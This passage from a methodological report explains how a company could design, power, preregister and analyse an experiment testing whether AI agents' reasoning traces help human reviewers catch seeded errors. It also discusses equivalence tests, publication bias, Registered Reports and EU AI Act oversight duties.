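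The calculation also ignores false alarms, so it covers only the hit rate, not sensitivity. Suppose the hit rate rises from 40% to 55% while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. Sensitivity (d′) then rises from 1.03 to 1.41, but a standard approximation suggests that the company would need about 100 reviewers to detect that increase with 80% power. With 34, it would have slightly less than a 40% chance of detecting it. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rates, because reviewers flag so few correct runs.

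Finally, some people don't finish the experiment. Of the 64 who began Lim and colleagues' single session, 13 didn't complete every phase. At a dropout rate of 20%, the company would have to recruit 45 people to end up with 36. Dissanayake and colleagues lost two task results, both from the last task of the session. Dropout is a particular problem in a crossover because someone who leaves halfway has worked under only one condition. If long traces make people quit, those who remain may be unusually patient.

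No simple formula covers all of this, so the company should use simulation. A program generates simulated reviewers with different levels of skill, runs of varying difficulty and an effect of traces that varies between them. It then generates a verdict for every review and applies the analysis planned for the real data. After 1,000 repetitions, the share in which the analysis detects the effect estimates the experiment's power, to within about 2.5 points if the power is near 80%. The company can then rerun the simulation with different numbers of reviewers or runs.

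The company should also simulate experiments in which traces have no effect, to check that the planned analysis finds an effect in only about 5% of them. The same check showed that the two-stage procedure produces too many false positives.

### Few readers and many cases

Radiologists test imaging aids with a related design, the multi-reader, multi-case study. The same radiologists read the same images with and without the aid, often several weeks apart so that they forget individual cases. Analysts usually treat both the readers and the cases as samples so that the results can generalise to new cases.

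These studies often use few readers and many cases because radiologists' time is expensive and stored images are plentiful. The company could similarly use 16 seeded errors per condition instead of four, which reduces the number of reviewers given by the formula to nine. However, each would have to judge 64 runs, which takes more than five hours at five minutes a run. The formula also underestimates how many reviewers are needed when the number is this small, and results from nine people reveal little about how others would respond to traces. This design would suit a company that employs nine reviewers and wants to know only how traces affect them.

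Having each reviewer check every run twice, once with its trace and once without, would control for differences between runs even better than rotating the sets. But a reviewer who remembered that the paper supplier's contract allowed no surcharge would already know the answer the second time. An invoice with an odd story behind it may be easier to remember than one mammogram among hundreds. Reviewers might forget the invoice after several weeks, but they could still remember to check contracts.

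### A model of every verdict

The analysis has to match the design, but in software engineering it often hasn't. Vegas and colleagues examined 38 papers with crossover experiments from 2012 to 2014. In 29%, the researchers used tests that treat a person's two scores as if they came from different people. In 58%, they paired the scores but ignored period, order and carryover without evidence that this was safe.

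Vegas and colleagues demonstrated both mistakes with their own 22 students, who found 55.3% of faults with one testing technique and 47.0% with the other. The test for separate people gave p = 0.267 and the paired test gave half that, p = 0.133, though neither result was significant. They recommend a mixed model, which can account for period, order and repeated results from the same person.

The company's version predicts whether a reviewer will flag a run. If P is the probability of a flag, then

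z(P) = b₀ + b₁·trace + b₂·faulty + b₃·(trace × faulty) + b₄·half + b₅·order + reviewer + run.

The function z is the one used to calculate d′. "Trace" is 1 if the reviewer has the trace and 0 otherwise, and "faulty" is 1 if the run contains an error and 0 otherwise. "Half" marks the second half of the session, and "order" marks reviewers who started with traces. The last two terms are random effects. They account for differences in how readily reviewers flag runs and how often runs are flagged, without a separate estimate for every reviewer and run.

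The company's earlier results show what the first four numbers mean. If the other terms are left at zero, the model gives the following values:

| | Log only | Log and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run | b₀ = −1.28 (10% flagged) | b₀ + b₁ = −0.84 (20% flagged) |
| Faulty run | b₀ + b₂ = −0.25 (40% flagged) | b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 0.13 (55% flagged) |

So b₁ = 0.44, b₂ = 1.03 and b₃ = −0.06. Here b₂ is d′ with the log alone, and b₃ is the change in d′ when reviewers also have the trace, the same small drop as in the earlier calculation. Testing whether b₃ differs from zero therefore tests whether traces change sensitivity.

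As written, the model allows practice to change how readily people flag runs but not how well they tell faulty runs from correct ones. The company should add "half × faulty" and "order × faulty" terms so that practice can change both. It should also let the trace's effect on sensitivity vary between reviewers and between runs, or the estimates will look more precise than they are.

The order term may reflect carryover or better reviewers in one group. The company keeps the term in the model whatever its value and doesn't use it to decide which data to analyse.

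To study the four kinds of error, the company replaces "faulty" with a separate term for each kind and combines each term with "trace". The model then estimates the trace's effect on detection of each kind. With 36 reviewers, each kind of error gets only 36 reviews per condition, so a 95% interval for the change in its hit rate would extend about 20 points either way. The study could therefore detect the 30-point gain imagined earlier for errors that the trace reveals, but probably not the 15-point loss for errors that it explains away.

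### What to decide in advance

Many of these choices could change the result, so the company should preregister them, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting any data.

| Decision | The company's plan |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | The change in sensitivity (b₃), with hit and false-alarm rates reported beside it |
| Other outcomes | The ratio of mean review times and the change in the calibration gap |
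| Smallest effect of interest | A change in each outcome that would alter the company's decision, for use in equivalence tests |
| Sample size | The numbers of reviewers and runs chosen by simulation, with no analysis until everyone has finished |
| Exclusions | Only rules that the company can apply before reviewers see either display |
| Unopened traces | Reviews count under the assigned display, whether or not the reviewer opened the trace |
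| Scoring | The acceptable steps and reasons for each seeded error, and the procedure for unplanned errors |
| Timing | When the clock starts and stops, and how to treat long pauses |
| Model | The full formula, and which terms to drop if the software can't fit it |
| Carryover | All the data in the main analysis, with first-half results reported separately |
| Kinds of error | The predicted effect of the trace on each of the four kinds |

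Naming one main outcome matters because every additional test adds another chance of a false positive. If traces had no effect and the company ran three independent tests at the 5% level, it would have a 14% chance of finding at least one significant result.

Researchers can easily forget to plan what they will do if the software can't fit their model. With only a few seeded errors, the software may be unable to estimate how much the trace's effect varies between runs. An analyst who then tries several simpler models could unintentionally choose the one with the most favourable result. Simulating the experiment beforehand shows how often the fit is likely to fail.

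The company may still have to depart from the plan. It should then explain the change and report the results both ways.

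## Null results and why to publish them

Suppose the company follows its plan and finds no significant difference between reviews with and without traces. Traces may make no useful difference, or the test may have been too imprecise to detect one. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show which is true. It means only that the result would not be surprising if traces had no effect, and the same result might be just as unsurprising if traces raised the hit rate by 10 points.

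### How small is too small to matter

To conclude that an effect is too small to matter, the company first has to decide how large an effect would change its decision. This is the smallest effect of interest. Suppose a trace adds three minutes to each review, 1% of payments are faulty, and each missed error costs 50 hours of work, or 3,000 minutes. If false alarms stay the same, showing traces breaks even when the hit rate rises by

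3 ÷ (0.01 × 3,000) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. A smaller gain isn't worth the reading time. The company records this figure in its preregistered plan.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects as large as the bound. The usual method combines two one-sided tests. One tests whether the change in the hit rate is above −10 points, and the other whether it is below +10 points. If both are significant at the 5% level, the company can conclude that the change lies between the bounds. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them. (The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.)

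| Change in hit rate | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 points | −3 to +7 | No | Too small to matter |
| +2 points | −14 to +18 | No | Undecided |
| +6 points | +3 to +9 | Yes | A real gain, but too small to matter |
| +15 points | +6 to +24 | Yes | A real gain that may or may not be worth the time |

Ruling out a modest effect usually takes more people than detecting a large one. The company planned on 36 reviewers, which would give it only about a 23% chance of passing the equivalence test even if traces made no difference. For an 80% chance, it would need about 82 reviewers, assuming a hit rate of 40% in both conditions and the same correlation between verdicts as before.

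The company would need only about 60 if it cared just about the upper bound. It would leave traces out whether they did nothing or did harm, so it only needs to know whether the gain is below 10 points. A company that already shows traces might care more about the lower bound, so a published report should give the whole interval.

### Two published results

Fernandes and colleagues predicted before their experiment that both kinds of reasoning would help people solve more problems. But people who saw the summary scored about the same as people who saw only answers. The researchers say the summary "preserved" performance, but they only found no significant difference (p = 0.64), which doesn't show that performance was the same.

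An equivalence test can show how far the data support the stronger claim. The two groups, of 189 and 187 people, differ by 0.05 standard deviations in favour of answers alone, with a standard error of about 0.10. The 90% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.22, where positive numbers mean that the summary group did worse. At those limits, the summary group would have solved about 0.18 more or 0.32 fewer problems on average.

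The two groups are equivalent if the smallest effect of interest is 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.44 of a problem (p = 0.008 for the weaker of the two tests). If it is 0.2, or 0.29 of a problem, the test does not establish equivalence (p = 0.07). For someone deciding whether to add summaries, the interval still rules out a benefit of 0.2, but not a harm of that size. Neither bound comes from the researchers' plan, so these calculations illustrate the method and don't confirm a prediction. If the true difference were zero, a study would need about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.2.

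The 12-person interface study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, by contrast, doesn't settle whether redesigning the trace affects accuracy. The researchers report "no effect on accuracy" in one place and no meaningful improvement in another, but their 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, or from roughly 12 percentage points lower with the redesigned trace to 22 higher. The redesign could therefore have made accuracy much worse or much better. The researchers acknowledge that the study had little statistical power.

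Nearly identical percentages can be just as uninformative. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rejected almost the same share of wrong answers with and without the trace. But each figure comes from only about 100 judgments, so the 90% interval for the difference extends at least 11 points either way.

A Bayes factor is another way to weigh evidence for a null, by comparing how well two hypotheses predicted the data, for example "no effect" and "some effect, probably of moderate size". The result depends on which effect sizes the second hypothesis treats as likely. For the summary result, if likely effects have a typical size of 0.3 standard deviations, the data favour "no effect" by about 2.8 to 1. If the typical size is 1, the ratio rises to almost 9 to 1, because the data fit a prediction of large effects poorly. Both figures assume a bell curve of effect sizes centred on zero.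 For the interface study, a typical size of 0.5 gives about 1.6 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. An equivalence test suits the company better because its bound comes directly from costs.

### What happens to unpublished nulls

Researchers often don't write up null results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments from a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. The programme reviewed each proposal in advance and required an adequate sample, so small samples alone don't explain the null results. Researchers published about 60% of the experiments with strong results and 20% of those with null results. They never wrote up 65% of the experiments with null results. Among the experiments they wrote up, the strength of the results was not significantly related to publication.

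Franco and colleagues also classified detailed emails from 26 researchers who had abandoned a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had prioritized other work. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* examined later projects from the same programme and found that researchers still left null results unwritten, but much less often than before. Even so, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, found that fewer than 2% of the political science articles that used statistics had abstracts reporting only null findings. They used language models to extract data from about 100,000 articles published from 2010 to 2024.

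Machine learning has a related problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. In 93% of the articles, researchers claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. The equivalent weak comparison for traces would be between reviewers who see a trace and reviewers who see only the output.

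Selective publication could make traces look much better than they are. If the true gain in the hit rate were 3 points and 100 companies each estimated it with a standard error of 5 points, only estimates of at least 9.8 points would be significant. About nine companies would get such an estimate by luck. If only they published, the published estimates would average about 12 points, four times the true gain.

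If only those nine published, other companies would conclude that traces clear the 10-point threshold. A company with 100,000 payments a year would then spend 5,000 hours reading traces to catch 30 more errors, which would save it 1,500 hours. It might also employ fewer or less experienced reviewers, believing that traces would compensate.

Published experiments may also overstate the harm AI explanations do, because a finding that they mislead people is more striking, and so more likely to be published, than a finding that they do nothing. Nobody has measured this bias in studies of reasoning traces.

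Inconclusive results are also worth publishing because other researchers can combine them. Combining ten studies as precise as the 12-person one would give an interval about a third as wide, if they all measured the same effect.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

A Registered Report is a paper that a journal reviews before the researchers collect their data. They submit the introduction and methods, and reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the experiment can answer it. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan or justify any departures. Preregistration alone records the plan but doesn't guarantee publication.

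*An Excess of Positive Results*, by Scheel and colleagues (2021), compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports. Less selective publication and fewer false positives probably explain part of this gap. But researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for hypotheses they already doubted.

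The guarantee binds the journal more than the researchers. According to *Registered Reports at Taylor & Francis*, researchers can withdraw an accepted paper, for instance to submit the results to a different journal. Some journals then publish a short notice of the withdrawal, so readers at least know that a study existed.

The format is available in software engineering, where many experiments on code review appear. ICSME 2026, a software maintenance conference, has a Registered Reports track. Its reviewers can give a plan "in-principle acceptance" if the outcome would interest the field whether it confirms or rejects the hypothesis. The researchers then run the study and submit the full paper to a journal.

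An experiment on traces suits this format well because the company records its runs and plants errors in them before recruiting anyone. Reviewers of the plan could inspect the runs and object to errors that are too easy to find or that only the trace reveals. The delay is a disadvantage because the company may be using a newer model by the time the journal accepts the plan. Adding a few runs from the newer model and analysing them separately could reduce that problem.

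### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside this category, but the Act covers systems like the one in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

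Neither article mentions reasoning traces. An action log might satisfy Article 12 even if it contains none of the model's reasoning. Article 14 refers to tools for interpreting a system's output, which could include a trace, but it doesn't require developers to show one. Article 14 also sets no hit rate or other numerical standard for effective oversight.

This makes experiments on reviewers relevant to compliance. A developer might add reasoning to a hiring tool to help people oversee it. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who saw reasoning overruled the AI less often, even when they had information the AI lacked. A good equivalence test could show that a trace adds too little to count as an oversight measure, and the developer would then need another one. That result would not justify deleting the traces, which may still help investigators after an incident.

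The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an EU amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Developers of hiring tools therefore have more than a year to test their displays.

### Objections to a null result

Even a null result with a precise interval can mislead if something in the experiment prevented the trace from having its normal effect. *More than meets the ITT* (Kane, 2024) describes seven ways this can happen in survey experiments and how to check for each. Most of them apply to reviews of agents' work.

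**Perhaps nobody read the traces.** Kane notes that studies of survey experiments often find that 15% to 40% of participants are inattentive. To check, the company can log how long each trace stays open and ask participants at the end about something that only the trace revealed, such as the currency the agent assumed. If they read the traces, people who saw that run with its trace should answer correctly more often than people who saw it without.

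Excluding those who fail this question would undo the random assignment. The company can instead give everyone an attention test before the first run and see whether traces helped the people who passed. If they didn't, inattention is unlikely to explain the null result. If reviewers also skip traces at work, the null result is still the right answer to whether showing traces helps.

**Perhaps reviewers already knew what they would have learned from the traces.** Employees who have read this agent's reasoning for months may know that it guesses currencies and check for that even when they have only the log. Kane calls this pre-treatment. The company should ask reviewers about this experience before the test and plan a separate comparison for those who are new to the agent.

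**A null result may mean the errors were too easy or too hard.** A 50% hit rate with the log alone doesn't rule this out, because every reviewer may have caught the same half of the errors and missed the rest. A trace may then have little chance of changing the hit rate. The report should therefore give the hit rate for each run.

**Perhaps the reviewers weren't qualified.** The gap between beginners and advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests that skill matters. The company should recruit people who do this work, give them practice runs with known answers, and report whether they could tell faulty runs from correct ones with the log alone. It could also add a few runs in which a note points to the doubtful step. If even the note doesn't raise the hit rate, the null result is weak evidence about traces.

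Reviewers who can do the agent's task themselves can also produce a null result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants use the web, and many redid the task. The researchers suspect that this evened out the results for the two displays. Several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life. An experiment should record how often reviewers redo the task, and allow it only as much as their job would.

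**Perhaps the effects cancelled out.** Traces might reveal some errors and make others look reasonable, so the company needs an interval for each kind of error. Even with 84 reviewers, the 90% interval for a single kind would extend about 11 points either way, too wide for the 10-point bounds. The company could then claim that traces make no important difference for its particular mix of errors, but it couldn't claim this for each kind.

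Kane also suggests comparing how much hit rates vary between runs with and without the trace. They may vary more with the trace if it helps on some runs and hurts on others. The result for summaries in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment could also hide opposite effects. The AI was right on half the ten problems, and the summary may have made people more likely to accept both its right and wrong answers. Comparing the problems it got right with those it got wrong would test this.

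### What to release

Readers can check these explanations only if they have the material. A report of a null result should include:

- the preregistered plan, with its date and every departure from it
- the runs as reviewers saw them in each condition, with the documents, the seeded errors, the right verdicts, and the exact model and version
- every verdict, confidence rating, review time and stated reason, without names, including those from people who dropped out
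- the records of which traces reviewers opened, and the results of the attention and practice tests
- the hit rate or false-alarm rate for each run in each condition
- the interval for every planned outcome, with the equivalence bounds and the costs behind them
- the code for the analysis and for the simulation that set the sample size.

The time figures matter because other organisations will have different ones. If a bank lost 500 hours to a missed error instead of 50, its smallest effect of interest would be 1 point, and a result that settled the question for the invoice company would not settle it for the bank. A company that can't publish real invoices can build its runs around invented suppliers. It may also want to keep a few runs unpublished for repeating the experiment, since reviewers who had read the published ones would already know the answers.
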